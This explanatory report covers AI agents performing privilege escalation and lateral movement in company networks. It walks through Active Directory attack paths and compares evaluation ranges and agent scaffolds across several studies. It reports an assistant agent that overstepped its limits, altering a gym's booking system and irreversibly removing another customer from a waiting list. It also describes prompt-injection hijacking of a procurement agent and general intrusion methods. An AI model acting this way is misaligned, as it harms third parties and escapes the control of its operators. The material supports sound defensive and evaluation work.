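# Privilege escalation and lateral movement by AI agents in enterprise networks

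## What do privilege escalation and lateral movement mean in a company's connected systems?

Privilege escalation and lateral movement are two stages of a computer intrusion. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than the intruder started with, on a machine or in the system that manages accounts. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine, account or service to another. An intruder usually needs both, because the first thing they get into, often an ordinary employee's laptop, is rarely their target. Criminals have long done this work by hand, and so have penetration testers, whom companies pay to break in and report how they did it. Since 2023 researchers have also given the job to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on computers. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, found 2 papers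 on such systems from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

Much of the vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE groups the behaviour by tactic, its word for the attacker's reason for an action. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Besides the two in this report's title, they include initial access (getting in), persistence (staying in), discovery (working out what is there), credential access (stealing account names and passwords) and exfiltration (stealing data). The tactics follow only a loose order, and an intruder may repeat discovery, credential access and lateral movement a dozen times before reaching anything valuable.

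### From one laptop to the account system

Calder Freight is an invented company with 600 staff. It runs its office network on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows machines. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Active Directory. Calder's staff sign in with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or token. Programs have credentials too. Calder's nightly backup runs under a service account, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person.

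Active Directory is divided into domains and forests. A domain is one administrative unit with its own accounts, password rules and domain controllers (the servers that store the accounts and check credentials). A forest is one or more domains that automatically accept one another's sign-ins. Microsoft's *Reviewing Key AD DS Terms* places the security boundary around the forest, not the domain. The owners of a forest keep control over the domains inside it, so a department that needs real isolation needs its own forest, as Microsoft's *Specifying Security and Administrative Boundaries* explains. Calder has a single domain in a single forest, so whoever controls its domain controllers controls every account on the office network.

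Calder also rents its email and payroll software from cloud companies. Staff reach these through an identity provider, a service that signs users and programs in to many other services. The same identities work in the office and in the cloud, so Calder's own servers and its cloud services together form a hybrid environment. To defend these systems, Calder uses endpoint protection, which is software on each laptop and server that looks for malicious activity and blocks or reports it. Its security operations team reads those reports and decides what to do about them.

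The intrusion begins when Dana, who works in billing, opens a convincing attachment that gives an intruder control of her laptop. The laptop is now a foothold, the first machine or account an intruder controls inside a network. The intruder can do roughly what Dana can do, such as read her mail and open the billing folder. They don't know how the network is laid out and have no administrator rights, even on the laptop. They might lose access if the laptop restarts.

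During discovery, the intruder learns part of the network's layout, including which servers exist and which accounts administer them. They also find that a billing clerk has permission to access almost nothing of interest.

The first privilege escalation is local, from ordinary user of the laptop to its administrator. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* explains that intruders can often get in and explore with ordinary access, but need higher permissions to achieve their goals. An administrator can read everything on the laptop, including credentials, and can interfere with the software that protects it. These rights apply only to that laptop, so to get into a server the intruder still needs an identity that the server will accept.

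Dana's account has administrator rights on a reporting server, so the intruder moves laterally by using her credential to sign in there. An intruder can also do this with their own remote-control software, but MITRE's *Lateral Movement* notes that real credentials and the network's ordinary tools may be stealthier. The intruder's activity looks like Dana's own work to the server's endpoint protection. The intruder now controls two machines but has no authority over the account system.

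Omar, a senior administrator, has signed in to the same reporting server and left his session open. A computer can make requests on behalf of anyone signed in to it, so an intruder who controls the server can act as Omar. This second privilege escalation happens in the identity system, not on a machine. The intruder is still on the same server but has gone from a billing clerk's permissions to those of someone who runs the whole domain. After one more lateral move, to a domain controller, they can reset any password at Calder. They have to act quickly because the security operations team may notice at any moment.

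### Permissions as a graph

A billing clerk's laptop at Calder leads to the domain controllers, though nobody decided that it should. Drawing the permissions as a graph, with points (nodes) connected by arrows (links), helps show how this happened. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) did this for a large organisation in *Heat-ray*. Their nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and a link from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. An account that can administer a machine has a link to that machine. Sign-ins also create links, but their direction is easy to get backwards. When Omar signs in to a server, the dangerous link runs from the server to Omar's account, because whoever controls the server can now act as him.

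Calder's route has five nodes:

Dana's laptop → Dana's account → reporting server → Omar's account → domain controller

The two outer links are unavoidable, because Dana has to use her laptop and Omar's job is to run the domain controllers. The two in the middle were choices. In March somebody gave Dana administrator rights on the reporting server so that she could install an update, and forgot to remove them. In June Omar signed in to the server to find out why a backup had failed. Dana's extra rights alone would expose one server full of billing reports, and Omar's session alone would be on a machine that her laptop cannot reach. With both in place, the laptop leads to everything. Ngo quotes John Lambert of Microsoft as saying, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." A review of Dana's permissions would miss the problem because no list has her name next to a domain controller.

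Following Microsoft's standard advice would have prevented both links. Under that advice, administrators sort accounts and machines into tiers, with the domain controllers and the accounts that run them in Tier 0, business servers in Tier 1, and ordinary users and workstations below. A lower tier must never control a higher one, and a credential from a higher tier must never appear on a lower-tier machine. Dana's rights over the server break the first rule, and Omar's sign-in breaks the second. Ngo says such violations are hard to avoid in daily operation because administrators work under pressure, old permissions remain after they are no longer needed, and people with two jobs get one account instead of the two Microsoft recommends.

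Dunagan and colleagues measured how common these routes were using 8.5 days of data from March 2007, covering 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million links. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that at least one person had signed in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could follow links to more than 1,000 other machines. Because an intruder might miss a brief sign-in, the researchers also tested a case in which every credential vanished from a machine straight after the sign-in. From 100 random starting points, the median intruder could still reach over 700 machines within a day.

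Those are possible routes, not actual break-ins, and they come from one very large organisation nearly twenty years ago. Dunagan and colleagues also note that a firewall or segmentation (dividing a network so that machines in one part can open only approved connections to another) will sometimes block a step that the permissions allow. But the pattern has lasted. Ngo cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to Tier 0, even though drawing these graphs is now standard industry practice.

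The 2007 data also shows that a few links account for much of the risk, which helps defenders. Dunagan's team built software that proposed links to remove and learned from which ones an administrator would accept. One round of removals cut the 981 dangerous starting machines to 453. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 remained. The early gains came largely from taking administrator rights away from groups with thousands of members and from changing automated scripts that signed in everywhere with powerful accounts.

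A route's length matters to an intruder. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) measures routes in hops because each extra hop is another chance to fail or be caught. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a fuller model of what happens when an intruder tries a link. If the attempt is detected, the attack ends. If it fails, that link closes but the intruder can try others, and if it succeeds, the next node becomes a new foothold. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder succeeds at each hop nine times in ten and has no second route. Calder's four-hop route would then succeed about 66% of the time, and an eight-hop route about 43%. An AI agent that does well on single steps in a test may therefore complete a whole route much less often.

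These models make the intruder's task look easier than it is because they assume the attacker already knows how the systems connect. The intruder on Dana's laptop had to discover the reporting server, notice Omar's session, and understand that the two together were more useful than either alone. Much of the skill lies in making these discoveries, which requires keeping track of scattered facts over many steps. Cloud services give an intruder more to discover. According to He and colleagues, when companies chain services from several providers, escalation routes appear that exist only at the level of the whole system.

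### Agents as intruders and as employees

In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to act, reading the result and acting again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and plan. The American standards agency NIST uses a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it to take actions. An agent can run commands and read the results itself, whereas early systems such as PentestGPT could suggest an attacker's next step but needed a person to type the command and paste back the result.

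Agents can enter Calder's story in three ways, and the evidence about each is different.

An agent directed to attack works for a person who wants it to break in. That person may be a criminal, a penetration tester with Calder's permission, or a researcher with a practice network. The agent does some or all of the intruder's work and starts with whatever access the intruder has, perhaps only the foothold on Dana's laptop. This is already happening outside laboratories. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, reports that malicious actors build AI models into their attack workflows, and MITRE's October 2026 edition added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

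The other two cases start with an agent that Calder itself installed. The agent is a node in the permission graph, like any employee. It signs in with keys or tokens, and somebody decided how many permissions to give it. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. Companies often give agents more because a tightly restricted agent keeps stopping to ask for permission.

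A hijacked agent uses its employer's permissions to carry out an outsider's instructions. One way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, in which the outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, and through it can alter contracts and approve payments. Security people call this a confused deputy. The attacker steals no credential, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted account performed the actions. In the graph, the hijacking adds a link from anyone who can get text in front of the agent to everything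 the agent can control, and an ordinary map of permissions would not show that link.

An agent oversteps when it goes past the access it was meant to have to finish a job somebody gave it, with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small domestic example that ABC News reported in August 2026. While booking gym classes for its user, a personal assistant agent changed the gym's booking system to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not undo. At Calder, the equivalent would be an agent that comes across Omar's open session on the reporting server while repairing a broken billing report and uses it, following the same route as the intruder.

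The boundaries are not always clear. The Australian guidance also describes an update agent with wide access to company devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to. This still seems closest to hijacking, even though the employee is an insider and the agent did what it was told, because the harm started with a person using the agent's permissions to do something their own did not allow.

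## How is an AI agent's ability to move through a network tested?

Researchers test whether an agent could get from Dana's laptop to Calder's domain controllers by building practice systems for it to attack. The simplest kind is a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent has to break into a server and find a hidden string of text (the flag). Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, points out that these tasks are easy to mark because a program only has to check the string. Ghanem spoke for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models.

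Agents have become very good at such puzzles. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a set that the research organisation RAND had earlier given to people. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, despite having eight hours and help from the chatbots available in August 2025. Claude Code solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

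Results on the usual test puzzle are weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a long intrusion. Ghanem describes the puzzle as a handful of Linux containers that can all connect to one another, with few false leads and no realistic monitoring. The agent doesn't have to work out the network's layout or remember a password it found an hour earlier.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has compared one model's performance on single tasks and longer scenarios. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's model solved all 22 single tasks at least once and averaged 98% on the network tasks. It averaged 28% on 11 longer scenarios and never solved four of them. A later model averaged 59% on the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

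Testing in a cyber range, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises, comes closer to a real intrusion. Ghanem's team uses virtual machines with different operating systems, puts firewalls between them and spreads related clues across them. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of another part of the network. Good ranges are scarce, and Ghanem suspects this is partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

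### How the set-up changes the score

If an agent starts outside the network and fails to break in, testers learn nothing about how well it would have moved around inside. An assumed-breach test avoids this by starting the agent inside. AISI does this in its ranges because attackers have many ways of getting in. The score leaves out the difficulty of breaking in, so a 30% success rate does not mean the agent has a 30% chance of taking over a company from the internet.

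The builders of a range usually plant a route to the objective. A real network may not have one, although *Heat-ray* showed that routes can be very common. Planting a route can also make an agent look worse than it is, because automatic marking may miss a valid route that the builders didn't foresee. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has no planted flaws or set routes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of 226. But these challenges involve breaking into specific real products, which is a different skill from crossing a company's network.

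Researchers then have to decide what counts as success. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the range The Last Ones, but completed all 32 in only 3 of 10 attempts. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, which may matter a great deal if the agent has already reached sensitive files. It can also make an agent look close to an objective when one difficult step is still blocking it.

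Scores also depend on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, an agent may use. Evaluators usually set a limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million limit would have recorded a full-solve rate of zero for all of them. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford, so a score from a test with a low limit is best read as a minimum estimate of the agent's ability.

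Larger token budgets eventually stop helping, because the agent spends the extra tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

An agent's results also vary a lot from one run to the next, and ten runs is a small sample. If an agent fully solves a task in three of ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some researchers report the average over several runs, while others count a task as solved if any run succeeds. The second figure is always at least as high, and it is more relevant when an attacker can fail without consequences. Researchers need to reset the network between runs. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress a different model had left on the target.

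Estimates of how long tasks would take a person help to compare them, but they are imprecise. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that evaluators timed experts on just over a third of AISI's shorter tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of those shorter tasks take eight hours or more. An agent may also need much more or much less time than a person, because agents struggle with some things people do quickly and find some slow human work easy.

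### Thirty-two steps in a row

An agent's risk of failing at some point grows quickly as a route gets longer than Calder's four hops. Suppose a range has 32 steps, the agent gets one try at each, and every step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. The chance of a full solve is then the chance of success at one step raised to the 32nd power.

| Success per try | Average steps completed | Full solves | Full solves with one retry per step |
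|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | 99.7% |

When a test takes a few dozen steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time almost never finishes, while one that succeeds 99% of the time usually does. A small improvement on individual steps can therefore produce a large jump in how often the agent finishes, and a test that counts only finished attempts could show almost no progress until shortly before the jump.

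The last column shows how much the results depend on allowing only one try per step. If a failed try has no consequences and the agent can try once more with the same chance of success, 90% per try becomes 99% per step, and full solves rise from 3% to 72%. Real agents retry, and AISI notes that a long run gives them room to explore and correct mistakes. Alternative routes help in a similar way, because an agent that can't get into the reporting server may find another machine where an administrator has signed in.

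Real steps are not independent, though. An agent that has misunderstood the network may repeat the same mistake on every retry, so its second try is much less likely to succeed than the table assumes. Steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 10% of the time, the average success rate per step is 97%, which in the simple model would give about 40% full solves, but the true figure is 10%. To predict how an agent will do on a long route, researchers need to know which steps stop it and whether it can find a way around them.

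### What the available tests include

Many tests contain little movement between machines. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, compared six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. Lateral movement made up 11% of the tasks in MHBench, 10% in Game of Active Directory, 7% in 3CB and 6% in AutoAttacker's benchmark. It made up none of the tasks in NYU-CTF-Bench or AI-Pentest-Benchmark. The 7% for 3CB overstates how much an agent has to move between machines, because each scenario has only about one target machine.

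Benchmarks also cover domain sign-in unevenly. Game of Active Directory includes a complex set of Windows accounts and permissions, while MHBench has larger networks but no Windows machines. Missotten and colleagues say that segmentation and domain sign-in deserve more attention, but they do not count how many benchmarks include them. They contrast the small share of lateral movement in tests with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on it. That estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, which is no longer online, so it is weak support for any exact target for how much of a test should be lateral movement.

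Some newer tests are much closer to an office network. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight company-like test networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on an attack route and 113 are decoys. Firewalls and separate subnets prevent the agent from scanning everything at once, so it has to reach other machines through those it already controls. Some machines restart during the test, and the agent loses its access to them unless it has arranged a way back in. Others run anti-virus software.

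At the hardest of three difficulty levels, the agent receives only the address of an entry point. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the easiest also includes details of specific weaknesses. Each agent had three runs per range, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The time limit probably affected the results for slower models, since GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes.

The best of the six agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 31.7% at the hardest level averaged over three runs, and 43.9% when a task counted as solved if any run succeeded. The scores are based on how many machines the agent compromised, not how many whole networks it took over. With detailed hints, its average rose to 46.3%. The map alone gave several agents little help, because they still had to match the clues to particular machines and work out how to reach them.

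Agents wasted many steps on decoys and often failed to search what they had already captured. In one range, they took control of a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the credentials that led to the company's source code and, from there, to the next machine. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, also failed on this range.

Liu and colleagues had run these tests by June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The tests did not cover Windows domains or attacks on cloud permissions, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could use Omar's session to take over Calder's account system.

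The long scenarios that were so difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. Irregular starts from a real incident, works out the decisions the attacker faced, and arranges them in an attack tree, a branching diagram that shows what each step requires. It then builds a new network around the tree. The suite can test one task, one branch of a tree, or a whole campaign with several routes and dead ends. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive and monitoring tools that respond to its actions.

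Irregular records where the agent loses track of the network, picks a bad branch or fails to recover from its own mistake. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the scenarios are. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defenders and other people in a working company.

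A success rate on such a suite means little without some idea of how hard the scenarios are. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score difficulty before any agent takes the test. Human scorers look at six capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. They score the first five separately for each step, usually from 0 to 10. A step below 4 should be manageable for a newcomer to security research, while 9 or more calls for top experts. They score planning once for the whole scenario. The scores combine as follows:

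Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Scenario score = ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)) + planning score / 5

Here c₁ to c₅ are the capability scores for one step, and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. The exponentials give most weight to the hardest item, so a step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall. But many easy steps can still add up to a high score. 32 steps at 3.0 each give a scenario a score of 6.4 before anything is added for planning, which is near the top of the range Irregular considers suitable for an experienced researcher.

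Irregular tried the scoring system on a ten-step exercise based on a Russian espionage group. Lateral movement was the hardest step, scoring 3.4, and the whole scenario scored 5.4. Irregular notes that signing in to another machine with a known password is trivial, so the scorers assess how hard it is to find the password and use it without raising an alarm. The scores still depend on the scorers' judgement, although Irregular gives them written guidelines and has colleagues review the results.

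### Alerts and active defenders

In AISI's ranges, nobody defends the network and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts, so it can scan noisily, guess wrong and try again. At Calder, a failed sign-in might lead the security operations team to disconnect Dana's laptop. Each retry then gives the team another chance to catch the agent, so the 72% in the first row of the table is no longer realistic.

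In some of their ranges, Liu and colleagues included simulated defenders that react to suspicious activity such as repeated failed sign-ins. Agents got past some anti-virus software by changing their attack code, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services set up to expose intruders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), adding defending agents reduced attackers' success rates from 41–100% to 0–55%.

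Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They say models can already solve nearly all the puzzles and may soon be able to complete undefended ranges too, at which point neither test would distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone cannot measure.

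They acknowledge that these tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time against an inexperienced team may fail every time against a good one, so evaluators would have to describe the defence as carefully as the attacker's budget. Undefended ranges would still be useful for judging the danger to organisations with little monitoring. AISI limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to such targets, saying the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access.

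## What did research agents achieve, and how much depended on the software around the model?

Much of the published evidence on agents in company-like networks comes from university researchers, who tested models from 2024 to early 2026 on practice networks where nobody responded to alerts. Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparisons within the studies are still useful. Several teams ran the same model in different scaffolds, or different models in the same scaffold, which helps show how much of an agent's ability comes from each. This matters to a company like Calder because, if the ability depends mostly on a good scaffold, the threat comes mainly from attackers who can build or obtain one. If it depends mostly on the model, each new release gives the ability to everyone who can use it.

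### Incalmo: planning without typing commands

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest cases for the scaffold's importance. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 practice networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Ten were designed by hand, including one modelled on the credit agency Equifax, where intruders copied data from 48 databases in 2017. A program generated the other 30. The agent starts from the attacker's own machine with a goal and some details of the target, such as a range of addresses. It has to copy key files or take control of key machines, using only publicly known weaknesses.

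The team first tried existing systems on ten of the networks, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main models. Almost all attempts failed. The best system was a simple scaffold that gave the model a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the goal, such as attacks on services with no weakness, and it got many of the relevant ones wrong. Every command's output went into the model's context (the text it can see while working), and in one run the history reached 54,000 tokens. PentestGPT, with a person typing in its suggestions, gave up after at most six commands.

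In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher permissions, search for information, or copy data out. Ordinary software, not the model, then works out the commands and runs them. A database records what Incalmo has found, one service lists possible attack routes, and another keeps control of the captured machines.

This division helps because a model can mistake its own command-line errors for facts about the network. If it sends a malformed attack to a vulnerable server and the attack fails, it may conclude that the server is secure and abandon what may be the only route to everything behind it. In Incalmo, the model only chooses the move, and prepared code carries it out, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. With the database, the model also doesn't have to search an hour of old output for a password.

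Singer's team gave each system five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. When both used Sonnet 4, Incalmo acquired at least one critical asset (a key machine or file) in 37 of the 40 networks, and the command-line scaffold did so in 3. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

The success criterion was generous: a network counted if any of the five trials captured at least one asset. Incalmo was fairly reliable, capturing at least one asset in all five trials in 28 networks. But it captured every asset in only nine networks, even with the five trials combined. Sometimes the model stopped after its first success. In the three networks where Incalmo failed completely, it needed to scan from outside and then again from a captured machine, but the model didn't seem to understand that the second scan could reveal something new.

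The team then changed one part at a time, using the original ten networks. Incalmo succeeded in six to nine of them with each of ten different models. The small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database in the Equifax-like network, where Sonnet 4 using a command line had taken a single file. When the team replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, no model succeeded in any network. Removing the model's access to the database and route service had a smaller effect, with models succeeding in one to five fewer networks.

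These results support the scaffold, but they don't show that separate planning made it work. In a further test on three networks, the team replaced the ordinary software with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5. Incalmo failed in all three networks when these agents handled all five kinds of task, but succeeded in all three when they handled only lateral movement. Much of Incalmo's advantage therefore came from reliable code with a library of known attacks. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that this design hides a major difficulty of real intrusions, which is recovering when a command goes wrong.

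Incalmo needed both its library and a model that could decide what to do next. Caldera, a MITRE attack tool with over 1,000 prepared actions but no language model, captured nothing in the ten networks.

The scaffold, Incalmo, may also be overfitted to its test, because Singer's team studied failures on ten MHBench networks before designing it and then evaluated it on the same benchmark. MHBench has no Windows machines, so the results are little evidence of how an agent would do against Calder's account system.

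### Cochise: from a few accounts to whole domains

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) of TU Wien in Vienna tested agents on Windows accounts. They used Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with three domains on five Windows servers, where software imitates the activity of ordinary users. The agent starts on a Linux machine already inside the network, a setup called assumed breach. It has a list of possible usernames but no passwords.

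Their scaffold, Cochise, also separates planning from execution, but language models do both jobs. The planner keeps a written tree of tasks and findings. It gives one task at a time to an executor, which runs commands, reads the results and reports back. The executor keeps no memory between tasks, so anything missing from the planner's notes may be lost.

A replication report by Happe and Cito (2026), also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, lists the study's five model set-ups, each of which had six runs of up to two hours. The best set-up, with OpenAI's o1 as planner and GPT-4o as executor, compromised at least one account in every run and five different accounts overall.

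Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per compromised account, which is the mean of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by the 11 compromises, including repeats, gives about $12.60. Both figures are low compared with the $100–300 an hour that penetration-testing companies typically charge, although a human tester would also be expected to explain the findings and avoid breaking anything.

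The choice of model made a large difference within this one scaffold. According to a summary on the website llm-pentest-papers, the o1 and GPT-4o pair averaged 1.83 accounts per run, compared with 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.33 for the models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.26 per run, so an attacker could have afforded many more attempts with it.

About 36% of the leading pair's commands were invalid. The agent often corrected them, but some errors were hard to recognise. For example, a program might accept a meaningless value and then report a network problem, misleading the agent about the cause. Happe and Cito also describe agents pursuing dead ends and losing information between the planner and the executor. The o1 runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads still open.

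The same agent read a script in a shared folder, recognised the password inside and tied it to an account, which an ordinary security scanner can't do. But it failed to treat an unusual word in a message between two users as a possible password.

A year later, Happe and Cito (2026) reported very different results in *Cochise*. They ran a 630-line version of the scaffold on the same practice network, five times with Claude Opus 4.7 and five times with Gemini 3 Flash. Every run took over at least one domain, and each model took over all three in three of its five runs.

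The average cost per account fell to $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. These figures exaggerate the progress, because capturing one domain controller adds every account in its domain to the count. Going from a handful of accounts to the whole network is still a large change. The newer Cochise has a shared store of findings that the 2025 version lacked, which may have helped. But Happe and Cito attribute its offensive ability to the models, and say they found the improvement especially concerning.

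### How agents fail on longer routes

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs from five scaffolds, including PentestGPT and Cochise. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge, typed a command incorrectly, or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but managed the attack poorly. Some agents forgot a password they had found earlier. Others settled on one route too soon, kept exploring without acting on what they found, or completed several steps without connecting them.

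Better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures on short web puzzles, but only 21% of those on Game of Active Directory. Two researchers read and classified the runs, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement, but the difference between short and long routes is large.

Mamun's team, at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, tested how much a good plan would help agents. They built a Windows network with separate subnets and endpoint protection, and gave agents two lateral-movement scenarios. In the first, as on Calder's reporting server, an administrator is still signed in to the captured machine, and the agent must use this to reach a protected file elsewhere. In the second, the agent starts with administrator rights on a server that staff use to reach other machines, and must make several moves to reach the domain controller.

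Each model worked in three modes. In one, it followed an expert's plan, which had nine steps in the first scenario and ten in the second. In another, it received background information but wrote its own plan. In the fully autonomous mode, it had only the objective and what it could learn from its first machine. The table shows how many steps each model completed in its best run of the first scenario.

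| Model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result |

Three models finished the expert's plan, in 17 to 33 minutes. Despite the good plan, the other two executed it poorly and stalled early. In the second scenario, no model completed the expert's plan. The two Claude models came closest, with six of ten steps, while the best fully autonomous run completed 10 of the 20 steps in its own plan.

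Opus completed 19 of its 20 steps. It failed only to get the administrator's credential, and it reached the protected file by another route. Sonnet completed 16 of 20 steps when fully autonomous and never reached the file. Mamun and colleagues selected each of these runs as the best of several attempts, so an attacker's typical run may do worse. The fractions are also hard to compare across modes, because a model that writes its own plan sets the number of steps.

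An agent given an expert's plan gets structure, but it also learns that a route exists and roughly where it goes. The results therefore show the value of knowing the network as much as that of a scaffold that keeps the agent organised.

Agents in this study often got stuck repeating themselves. In its fully autonomous run, Sonnet tried and failed 15 times to obtain one administrator credential, using about 260,000 of the run's 1.25 million tokens.

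### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Singer's team concluded that Incalmo's high-level tasks mattered more than model size. The evidence for this is good for the models and networks they tested. Changing the model made a modest difference to Incalmo's results, while changing the scaffold turned near-total failure into near-total success. But Incalmo's software did the work that was hardest for weaker models, so a better model had little room to improve the results.

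Deng's team varied both the model and the software around it. This table shows how many of the five Game of Active Directory servers each combination compromised in its best of three runs.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PentestAgent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

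Every scaffold gained one more server with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. With either model, Cochise also gained one more server than the other scaffolds, so neither the model nor the scaffold clearly mattered more.

The model mattered more than the scaffold on 104 web puzzles. The five scaffolds solved 27–39% with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5, so the worst scaffold with the newer model narrowly beat the best with the older one. Deng and colleagues argue that many scaffold features had made up for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as a short context or poor knowledge of security tools, and that better models needed those features less. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds narrowed only slightly, though, from 12 percentage points to 9.

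The same team then built PentestGPT V2, a scaffold for the problems they expected to last. It keeps its findings outside the model's context and estimates each route's difficulty before pursuing it. With GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it compromised three or four of the five servers. Four older scaffolds compromised zero to two with the same models. This is the best evidence that a scaffold could still greatly improve a strong model's results in early 2026.

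That second comparison left out Cochise, and the earlier figures for Cochise are lower than those its creators reported. Deng's team found that Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash compromised two servers at best. Happe and Cito, using a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, took all three domains, and therefore at least three servers, in three of five runs. Deng's team used an earlier version of Cochise, and differences in running time or settings may also have contributed. A gap this large with nearly the same model makes it risky to rank scaffolds using one team's tests of rival scaffolds.

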